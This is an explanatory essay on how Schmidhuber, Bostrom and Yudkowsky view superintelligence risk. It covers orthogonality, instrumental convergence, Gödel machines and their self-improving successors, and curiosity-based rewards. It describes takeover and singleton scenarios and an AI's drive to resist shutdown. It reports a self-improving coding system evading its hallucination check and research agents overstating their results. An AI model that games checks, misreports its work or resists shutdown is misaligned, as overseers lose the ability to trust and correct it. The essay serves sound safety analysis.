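# Jürgen Schmidhuber, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the risk from superintelligence

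## What the three thinkers agree on, and their opposite verdicts

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that such a machine could design a still better one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have each spent decades on this idea. They agree that machines will improve themselves, overtake humans and eventually spread far beyond Earth, but they disagree about what this means for people. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die, while Schmidhuber expects the machines to be occupied away from humans. Bostrom thinks everyone could die, though he now argues that the risk may be worth taking fairly soon.

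### The three men

Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist whose laboratory developed the LSTM, a neural network that can carry information across long sequences such as speech. His main goal since age 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire, according to a conference biography, ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026). Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced that he became the Tokyo company's chief scientific advisor in September 2026 and joined the work of its self-improvement laboratory.

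Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger from advanced AI to wide public attention.

Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, the institute's president.

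### The concepts they share

Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. Der Spiegel (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a model programs a more powerful copy of itself, that copy builds a better one, and so on. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, more strictly requires a learning algorithm written in a general programming language, with instructions that can change the algorithm itself, and an outer procedure that keeps only the useful changes. A network that learns new images faster because it has already trained on other images does not qualify, since its way of learning has not changed.

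The standard for "useful" is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. A chess program might score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of p(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, where U(o) is the score of outcome o and p(o | a) is the probability of o after action a. The mathematics does not restrict which outcomes the function can reward.

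In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom stated that freedom as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to represent a complicated goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build, so it cannot establish on its own that superintelligent machines will be dangerous. It does mean that we cannot count on a sufficiently clever machine to work out what is good and then do it.

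The same paper contains the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made much of this case in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). His example was a robot built only to play chess, which has a reason to resist being switched off, because it wins no games while it is off, and to acquire more computers, because they would improve its play. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers specifically counteracted them.

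Together, the two theses form the core of the worry. A highly capable machine with a pointless goal would have a use for matter and energy, which humans also need to live. It would not have to hate anyone to be a danger. For the argument to hold, the machine must also be strong enough to take these resources, and what humans have must be worth the effort of taking.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A future in which humans survive as a powerless remnant could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

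### Four questions

| | Schmidhuber | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will machines improve themselves quickly? | Yes, though full self-improvement also needs hardware that improves itself | Probably; his 2014 book judged an explosive rise likelier than a slow one | Probably; he argued for a very fast rise in 2008 |
| Will they surpass humans? | Yes | Yes, if development continues | Yes, unless governments stop it |
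| Will they spread through space? | Yes, through the galaxy and then the visible universe | Yes in the long run, with or without human direction | Yes, using what they reach for their own goals |
| What happens to humans? | The machines mostly leave them alone, and may protect life out of curiosity | Universal death if the launch goes wrong, far longer and better lives if it goes right | Everyone dies, if anyone builds it with methods like today's |

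The three thinkers nearly agree on the first three rows, and such agreement was unusual among AI researchers in 2011. That year an interviewer emailed experts questions about AI risk and posted the replies on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded. Most of the experts did not answer. One who replied anonymously thought the whole development was unlikely in the foreseeable future, and another thought humanity was much more likely to destroy itself by other means.

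In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber was asked how probable it was that badly made AI would wipe us out. He answered "Low for the next few months," though the question had set no time limit. He may have been joking, but taken literally, his answer is equally consistent with a one per cent and a ninety per cent chance of extinction this century.

The next question was whether an AI at or below human level could modify itself to reach "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours or days. Schmidhuber wrote "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there". He named the Gödel machine, his 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. His answer does not separate how fast such a jump would be from how soon it might come. Either way, he saw a high chance of a very sudden change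 within decades, a period his answer about extinction leaves out. Asked to compare AI with other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology, he guessed only that AI risks were "less predictable".

A reader in the discussion below the interview noticed another difficulty. Schmidhuber seemed to believe in a jump within hours or days, but also in many AIs competing with one another. The reader asked why the first machine to make the jump would not take over before the others caught up. It would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent or body that makes the world's highest-level decisions. Another reader replied that this depends on how quick the jump is and on what robots and networks the machine can use. That seems right, and it makes speed important, because many AIs can compete only if the rise is slow enough for several of them to take part.

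### Where Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky stand now

In his September 2026 note, Schmidhuber writes that self-improving software has become practical because computing is far cheaper than when he began in 1987, but that "full" self-improvement will also require self-improving hardware in the physical world. Factories and power stations take longer to rebuild than code, so this requirement is hard to reconcile with a complete jump in hours or days, though he may have had only software in mind in 2011. The hardware requirement also makes his picture of many rivals easier to believe. He is no more cautious than before about how far self-improvement can go, and told Der Spiegel in 2026 that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power."

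In an interview on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, which Metacast lists as *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), Schmidhuber dismissed fears of a conflict between humans and AI. He said superintelligent AI scientists will want to protect life because they will be fascinated by their own origins, but will be interested mainly in other AIs and in space. He also called a single superintelligence unrealistic and predicted an ecology of AIs with different goals.

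This optimism has limits, some of which Schmidhuber has stated himself. In a 2023 interview, summarised by the website VoiceRank, he said he worried much more about 60-year-old technology that could end civilisation within two hours, meaning nuclear weapons. He saw a "tremendous bias towards good AI", because people want AI that is good for them, but he conceded that there were no guarantees. The commercial argument also depends on customers choosing friendly products. They can do so only while AIs are products, and Schmidhuber expects AIs that set their own goals. He made the same distinction between the near term and the long run in his November 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*. He said the near future will centre on humans, but later "humans won't be able to follow", as quoted in organism.earth's collection of excerpts from the talk.

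Yudkowsky's position is the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares stated the condition more fully in an interview, acTVism's *Forscher warnt: „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025), saying that if humanity builds superintelligence with methods even remotely like the current ones, all life on Earth will end. This claim goes well beyond orthogonality, because it holds that today's methods give developers no reliable way to choose what the machine will pursue, and that nearly all the goals it might end up with are fatal to us.

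MIRI's researchers put the same view less starkly in *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025), where they predict an "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. They would not rule out its arrival within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms.

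### Is Bostrom still in Yudkowsky's camp?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the same concepts and feared the same outcome, so for years it made sense to treat them as allies. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) opposes the ban. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and likens it instead to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will also die without it. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," he writes. About 170,000 people already die every day.

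His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which works out at an expected 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everybody. Launching lengthens the average life if

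(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. In the general version the condition is x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, and made it no better, the same formula would put the highest acceptable chance of doom at one in three. The model also does not refute Yudkowsky on his own numbers. For someone who puts the chance of doom at 99 per cent, launching gives an expected 14 years and abstaining gives 40, so the model favours abstaining. At 95 per cent, launching gives 70 years, so the model favours launching. The two men therefore disagree partly about whether doom is very likely or nearly certain.

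Most of Bostrom's paper is about waiting to launch, an option that the crude choice between now and never leaves out. Delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In his basic timing model, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk starts extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

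He then assumes that safety research will go fastest once the real system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads this as a case for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), an article in the magazine Mindplex, describes a "striking evolution" from the precaution of the 2014 book. I would not quite call the change a conversion, because Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive today. In the forum post that accompanied the paper, he says that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential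 risk, but had put it off and might never write it. He adds that the best timeline, all things considered, depends on factors he left out. He also cites his own 2003 result that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, judged from the impersonal standpoint, which includes everyone who might live in the future.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky still share a theory of how superintelligence could kill everyone, but they are now opponents on what to do about it. Their disagreement is a little smaller than it sounds from the slogans, since Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

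### Two disagreements, often run together

What will happen to humans depends on how fast machines improve, what goals they end up with and whether they need anything that humans have. Evidence can, at least in principle, help us predict all three. But no experiment on an AI system will tell us how bad it would be if machines replaced humans, because that is a question of value. Someone could accept Schmidhuber's whole forecast, in which machines fill the galaxy and leave humans in peace on Earth, and still think that humanity had lost nearly everything it might have become.

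Bostrom's 2002 definition of "existential risk" refers to the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of its potential. Machines that humans build would also originate on Earth, so whether their takeover counts as a catastrophe depends on whether their existence has value. Yudkowsky thinks that a machine with more or less accidental goals would fill the universe with things of no value, so for him human extinction would also mean losing the future. Bostrom's 2026 calculation leaves out the distant future and counts only the deaths of people now alive as the loss from extinction. That makes extinction much easier to weigh against 170,000 deaths a day.

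Schmidhuber compares the present moment with the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago, and says something will "transcend" humankind as we know it. He also predicts that humans will be safe, but his comparison is about the machines and would hold just as well if he were wrong about that.

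## The Gödel machine: a program that improves itself and keeps its goals

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the change is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky largely agree about this design, but they disagree about what happens once other people can build such machines.

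### How the machine works

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with a program that has two parts running side by side. One part deals with the world, taking in observations and sending out actions. It can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other part searches for proofs, using axioms that the designer writes in advance and stores inside the program. Besides the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability, they describe:

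- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the program's own initial code
- the environment, as far as the designer knows it, which may be only a range of possible probability distributions
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- the utility function.

A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

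where t is the present time step, T is the last one and r is the reward at each step. Time spent looking for proofs is time not spent earning rewards, so the function takes the cost of the search into account.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them. It stops when it has proved a theorem of this form:

u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

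The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that setting off now is better than planning the perfect route. In another, a machine with a 100-year life proves that it should spend ten years building faster hardware "by exploiting the physical resources of its environment". This is instrumental convergence, though Schmidhuber doesn't call it that and lists it simply as a useful kind of self-improvement.

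### What the proof guarantees

Schmidhuber calls every such rewrite "globally optimal" because the right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the machine might do if it waited, including finding a better rewrite later. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false, and the machine should not be able to prove it. The machine therefore does not accept a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be worth more.

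This guarantee only compares switching now with waiting for whatever the machine's current searcher would find, not with every program that could exist. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they understate the risk of a power cut, the machine's proofs will rest on that error.

The search is also extremely slow. It tries short proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with every added instruction. With 16 possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, of the time. If that program needed 1,000 steps to produce its proof, a computer making a billion billion steps a second would take decades to finish running it, and proofs about real software would need much longer programs. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would have to find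 the first speed-up with the original slow search.

Some improvements cannot be proved useful, because of the limits Gödel discovered, so the machine must ignore them. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who says that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Engineers accept most improvements without proof, because they worked when tried.

### A goal that survives rewriting

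A Gödel machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. Schmidhuber considers whether it might switch to a bogus function that would give it enormous rewards, and answers that it cannot, because the machine evaluates the switch by its present function. He made the same point in his 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers.

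Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people because he does not want anyone murdered. In the Stanford talk transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he credits Schmidhuber with "pioneering work on self-modifying agents that preserve their own utility functions". So neither man expects a superintelligence to become kind just because it can edit itself.

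The exception for changes that serve the old goal could matter if rivals can read a machine's code. The machine might then amend its goal to include a real commitment to keeping promises, because rivals would then trade with it, which would serve the original goal.

More importantly, the machine preserves its goal as a formula, which may not capture what the designer meant. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two specified input bits are both 1. The designer presumably wants those bits to signal success. A machine that kept this goal perfectly would have a reason to take control of whatever sends the signal and make it send nothing else. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments a machine would do best to repeat one pleasurable action for ever and delete most of its own software. He calls these environments "uninteresting", but they might matter to people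 who shared one with the machine.

### Can a machine trust a cleverer successor?

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty in passing a goal from one machine to the next. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the setting, in which an agent builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another, like tiles across a floor. A noughts-and-crosses program can check its successor by working through every possible game. But a machine cannot work through every move of a successor cleverer than itself, so it needs a general reason to trust that successor.

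Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a mathematical system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter agent that follows the same rule. The natural argument is that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe, so the successor is safe.

The problem is the middle step. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. Let S be "blowing up the laboratory is safe". If T could prove in advance that whatever it proves safe is safe, that would cover S, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that blowing up the laboratory is safe. A trustworthy T therefore cannot provide the general guarantee that the agent needs. The agent could still approve a successor that uses weaker mathematics, but that successor could only approve one that uses still weaker mathematics,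 and so on.

This affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber writes that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. If the new code also relies on proofs from the same axioms, the machine seems to need the assurance that Löb's theorem rules out. It can still make changes that it can check directly, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine without altering its output. The obstacle applies to ambitious rewrites, which create a successor that the present machine cannot check in detail.

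This obstacle may not last. Yudkowsky thought it was "a dumb kind of obstacle" that might one day be resolved in a line of a textbook. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Schmidhuber had also allowed for a probabilistic Gödel machine, because real hardware makes errors and so no theorem about it is quite certain.

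Löb's theorem is therefore unlikely to prevent self-improvement. It worries Yudkowsky because, even with unlimited computing power, researchers could not say how a machine should trust a smarter successor. A machine could keep improving itself without that answer, and nobody would know whether it was keeping its goal.

### Is friendly AI doomed?

Schmidhuber thinks it would not be enough for somebody to work out how to build a machine whose goal is safe for people and stays safe. In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, he argues that attempts to ensure "only provably friendly AIs" seem doomed, an argument he had already quoted in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He expects that once somebody posts a practical recipe into which anyone can insert any utility function, many users will insert different ones, some of them in conflict with human goals. Physics and the supply of resources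 will then determine which machines multiply, and the survivors will define which values are good, "since only survivors promote their values".

The word "only" matters because Schmidhuber denies that anyone could stop other people from building unfriendly machines, not that someone could build a friendly one. He also takes the orthogonality thesis for granted, because his recipe works with any goal. The competition he describes rewards whatever helps a machine to multiply, whether or not it helps us. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this as a reason for alarm, so Schmidhuber must have other grounds for his confidence that humans will be safe.

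One LessWrong reader agreed with the argument but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds the recipe should not publish it. Secrecy could give people more time, but other researchers may find the same method, and a leak cannot be undone. So far, though, the teams behind the two practical descendants of the Gödel machine described below have both published their code. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce restraint through a ban that includes research into better algorithms. A ban needs far more cooperation than one scientist keeping a secret, but it does not rely on everyone who finds the recipe choosing to keep quiet.

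The argument also depends on there being several serious competitors, which is likely only if machcapability rises fairly slowly. Suppose that two machines improve at the same rate and one has a three-month lead. If their capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times ahead and may be able to prevent any contest. It would then be a singleton, and whoever built it, rather than natural selection among machines, would have settled its goal. In that case, trying to make the first machine friendly would not be doomed, but it would be the whole task and there would be no second attempt.

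A singleton could be good or bad, so this reply does not imply a good outcome. But it shows that Schmidhuber's argument is weakest if the jump is very sudden, a scenario to which he gave a high probability in 2011.

Even in a slow contest, the machine with the most ruthless values would not necessarily win. A patient machine that cared about people could gather resources as fast as its rivals and use them to help people later. But people need food and air in the meantime, and keeping them alive takes resources that a less caring rival could put into growth. How much this matters depends on how close the contest is.

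### Do the survivors decide what is good?

Schmidhuber's remark about survivors is almost certainly right as a prediction, because whoever is left will probably approve of their own values. But if we used it as a moral standard, we would have to approve of any winner, including a machine that had filled the galaxy with paperclips.

It is also the opposite of the rule Schmidhuber gave his Gödel machine, which must judge a change to itself by its current values, not by those its successor would have. Otherwise, any bogus utility function could be justified by its own standards once installed. If humans applied the same rule, they would use their present values to judge a future run by machines, and would give no weight to whether those machines approved of it.

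Schmidhuber also accepts that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and this deserves a better defence than the remark about survivors. Few people think that evolution should have stopped at bacteria for the bacteria's sake. Every human generation leaves the world to successors whose values it would partly dislike; a medieval bishop, for example, would surely have prevented modern morals if he could. If machines can understand things, enjoy them and care for one another, in greater numbers and for far longer than we can, then insisting that humans rule for ever begins to look like mere loyalty to our own kind. Humans could also lose first place without dying out, and could still live contentedly, as most people already do without being the cleverest person they know.

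This is a serious argument, and present human values might well endorse it, but it depends on what the machines are like. The bishop's successors were still human and shared most of the bishop's needs and feelings, whereas a machine with an arbitrary goal might share none. Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine "conscious", but only in the sense that it can inspect and change all of its own behaviour, which does not show that it enjoys anything. Someone might also be willing to hand over the world some day without being willing to be killed. Anyone who accepts replacement on these grounds has a strong reason to care which machines take over, and so not to leave the outcome solely to a contest for resources.

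### When tests replace proofs

A limited version of the self-improving program Schmidhuber imagined now exists, but it works without proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial in practice. Even an extra software tool may help one model and hinder another. So their system makes a change and then tests it.

The system begins with one coding agent, which is a language model plus some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting child goes into an archive if it runs and can still edit code, and the system then picks another parent. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance, because a mediocre one may lead to a good one later. The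 language model and the procedure for choosing parents never change.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had invented finer editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and chose the best. In a comparison run, the original agent, which stayed fixed, made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This is modest evidence of real recursion, since better agents were also better at producing further improvements.

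Schmidhuber's group then questioned how the system chooses parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system instead scores an agent by the share of tests that it and its descendants pass together. Suppose one agent passes 6 tests out of 10 but its descendants pass only 5 out of 40, which gives a combined score of 22 per cent. Another agent passes 4 out of 10 but its descendants pass 28 out of 40, so it scores 64 per cent and gets more children. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.778 with how good an agent's descendants were, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin machine's measure.

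| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What favours a rewrite | A proof of higher expected utility | The new agent's test score | The test scores of the new agent and its descendants |
| What can change | All the software | The code around a fixed language model | The code around a fixed language model |
| Where the goal is | In the machine's own axioms | In tests chosen by people | In tests chosen by people |

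Both machines started at 40 per cent on the 60 tasks. The Huxley machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin machine 53.3, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing is more impressive, as the Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley machine went from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Its best agent also matched a leading human-designed agent on 207 problems it had not trained on, solving one more when both used the same model.

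These scores are already out of date. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench, close to the most the test can measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that one newer self-improving system reached 78.3 per cent on the 60 tasks. That system used a different language model, so its gain over the Huxley machine may not come from better self-improvement.

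A Gödel machine contains its goal and checks every rewrite of itself against that goal. The newer systems use the same tests throughout, but nothing checks what else changes in an agent that passes them. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over the generations. Sixty tests have about a 55 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears in one task out of a hundred, and they will always miss a fault that appears only outside the laboratory.

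The Darwin machine has already shown a small failure of this kind. Its designers also tried to use it to reduce hallucination, where a model makes things up, but it got round the check meant to detect this, according to the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. A proof would not necessarily have helped, because it protects the stated goal from accidents during rewriting but cannot correct a badly stated one. If the utility function had been "pass the check", a Gödel machine could have proved that cheating was the best way to pass.

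Hidden tests help, and tests of safety might too. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent evolves alongside the coding agent. This could make the reviewer harder to fool, though its standards might also drift.

A deeper difference is that the original Gödel machine has a single life, so it cannot try a behaviour, see how it turns out and start again, as the new designs can. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of an agent's future descendants would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices, but they assume that proofs use no resources and that every test can be repeated. The second assumption is reasonable for fixing bugs in a sealed environment, where both teams ran their agents, but not for a machine able to take over the world, since nobody could reset the world afterwards. The Huxley paper, which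 Schmidhuber co-wrote, concedes that a self-rewriting agent "may eventually change in unexpected ways".

### How much AI research can AI do?

These systems improve the code around a model. An intelligence explosion would need machines that can also invent better ways of making models. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this in October for the research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked AI agents to find a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, the best attempt by recent frontier models achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

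The figure comes from a single invention, so it is a rough guide at best. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, though it accepts that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify. In one such case, reported by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, an agent from the start-up Weco spent eight days rewriting another agent, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. According to the same article, by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic. People still set the goals, tests and budgets.

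AI is therefore speeding up AI research well before it can do that research alone. Neither result shows how long this stage will last. It is the easiest stage in which to notice a system's goal going astray, because people still choose the tests. The Epoch agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. A self-improving system that relied on such reports instead of proofs could adopt a worse version of itself and record the change as progress.

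## The curious AI: would lack of interest protect humans?

A Gödel machine keeps whatever goal it starts with, so the choice of that goal matters a great deal. Schmidhuber has been developing one candidate, curiosity, since 1990. He presented it in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped found. Yudkowsky criticized the idea during the questions.

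### How to reward curiosity

The theory starts from the fact that if you understand something, you can describe it more briefly. A record of the Moon's position every night for a century fills a book, but someone who knows the law of gravity can recover most of it from a few numbers. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation*, turns this into a reward called compression progress:

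compression progress = bits needed to store the observed history before learning − bits needed to store the same history after learning.

The agent has two parts. A compressor looks for patterns in everything the agent has seen and done, and a second program chooses the agent's actions. The second program's reward is the number of bits the compressor has just saved.

Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green for 1,000 flashes. An agent that has not noticed the pattern needs one bit to record each flash, or 1,000 bits in all. Once it notices, a note such as "red, green, 500 times" might take 30 bits, and the agent is rewarded for the 970 bits it saves. It gets almost no reward for another 1,000 flashes, because it can already predict them. It gets none for a lamp that flashes at random, since there is no pattern to find. In one of his first versions, from 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded the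 agent for prediction errors, so the random lamp would have kept rewarding it indefinitely. In another paper that year, he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead.

An agent with this reward looks for patterns it does not yet know but could learn, and Schmidhuber thinks that scientists and artists do the same. Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of falling apples and much else. Einstein's general relativity shortened it again by explaining cases where Newton's predictions were slightly off. A tune bores us if we have just heard it fifty times and seems like noise if its rhythm and harmony are completely strange, so we prefer tunes with something new that we can pick up. Schmidhuber also applies the theory to juggling. When he practised in front of a mirror, he noticed "an idiotic grin" on his face whenever he made progress. His main paper on the subject, *Driven by Compression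 Progress* (2008), attributes the same drive to infants, dancers and comedians.

This is a rather convincing account of boredom. But a good theory of human curiosity could still be a bad goal for a superintelligence, which would search much harder than any person for ways to earn the reward.

### The encryption machine

In the Stanford talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber proposed compression as the only goal an AI would need. Yudkowsky told him that science does help an AI compress what it sees, but that the AI could achieve far more compression by building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s, shows the AI the result and later reveals the key.

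A device could encrypt a million 1s with a random 256-bit key and show the AI the result, which looks like a million coin tosses. The AI can find no pattern, so it needs about a million bits to store what it has seen. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can replace the whole stream with the key, the name of the cipher and the words "a million 1s", which together take a few hundred bits. It gets a reward of more than 999,000 bits for this, although it has learned nothing about the world except a random number.

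This account is Yudkowsky's, from several years later, and it does not include Schmidhuber's answer. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists an audio recording of the talk without a transcript, and Schmidhuber's web page links to videos of it but does not mention the exchange. Schmidhuber's writing is less sweeping than Yudkowsky's account suggests. His formula combines the reward for curiosity with any external reward, such as food, so people could also reward a curious AI for being useful. This extra reward would not help much if a day's useful work earned 1,000 points and each encryption device earned nearly a million.

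In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Moshe Looks credits a nearly identical objection to Steve Rayhawk and thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussion, so the objection does not depend on memories of the summit.

A curious AI would get bored with the device if the key never changed. But the device can pick a new key each time, and seeing a thousand old keys doesn't help the AI guess the next one. If the reward is only the number of bits saved on each stream, the AI can earn its million bits again and again.

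Looks points out that the key would be worthless to an AI with unlimited computing time. Such an AI could store the stream as "what comes out when you try every key until the result looks regular", which is already a short description. But a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for any real machine to try, and Schmidhuber designed his theory for machines with limited computing power.

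A better defence depends on how the reward is calculated. In the more detailed formula that Looks uses, the agent runs its old and new compressors on the same history, including the latest data, and its reward is the difference in how well they compress it. After seeing the trick once, an AI could add a general rule to its compressor to try any key that turns up on the earlier data. The old compressor could then already use the next key, so the new one would be no better and the AI would get almost no reward. The device would have to change the cipher as well, and the AI might eventually learn a general rule for that too.

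The AI may therefore get bored with this device, but that does not mean it would go back to studying the world. It could still build machines that turn out endless puzzles, each new enough to be interesting and easy enough to solve. Schmidhuber might be content to call that mathematics, and perhaps some of it would be, but it would not require any humans to be alive. Yudkowsky's wider point is that people imagining how a machine will maximise a goal leave out options that seem ridiculous to them, which the machine has no reason to do.

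To fix this, Looks suggests giving different kinds of data different weights. Compressing an encrypted stream would then earn the AI no reward, while compressing books or pictures of human faces would earn it some. This might make the AI's interests more like ours, but the result would depend mostly on the weights, and somebody would have to get them right. An AI that valued new pictures of faces could generate them without any people.

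### From fascination to indifference

Schmidhuber expects many AIs with many goals, and his optimism does not depend on having found the perfect goal. He argues that humans will be safe because superintelligent AIs will be more interested in other things. According to this indifference argument, the AIs will mostly ignore humans and therefore will not set out to harm them.

Schmidhuber expects AIs to be interested in humans at first. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that their fascination with us would last until they understood life and civilisation. He was more cautious in his Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, published the same year, in which only some AIs remain fascinated with life and most turn to the opportunities in space.

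An AI's fascination with humans could protect them at first, and its indifference could protect them later, but hardly both at once. Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity implies that the fascination will end if the AI runs out of things to learn about humans, and any protection that depends on it would end then too.

A curious AI might take a very long time to learn all it could from humans. They are the only species known to have built a civilisation, and they keep producing new music and new politics. An AI that killed them all would destroy a source of data that it might never be able to replace. That gives it a reason to keep some humans alive, but not to keep eight billion of them or let them live as they like. A few thousand might supply most of the patterns. The AI could also learn more from experiments than from watching, and Schmidhuber's agents choose their actions to produce informative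 data. Its interest could therefore lead it to experiment on humans, as medical researchers do on mice.

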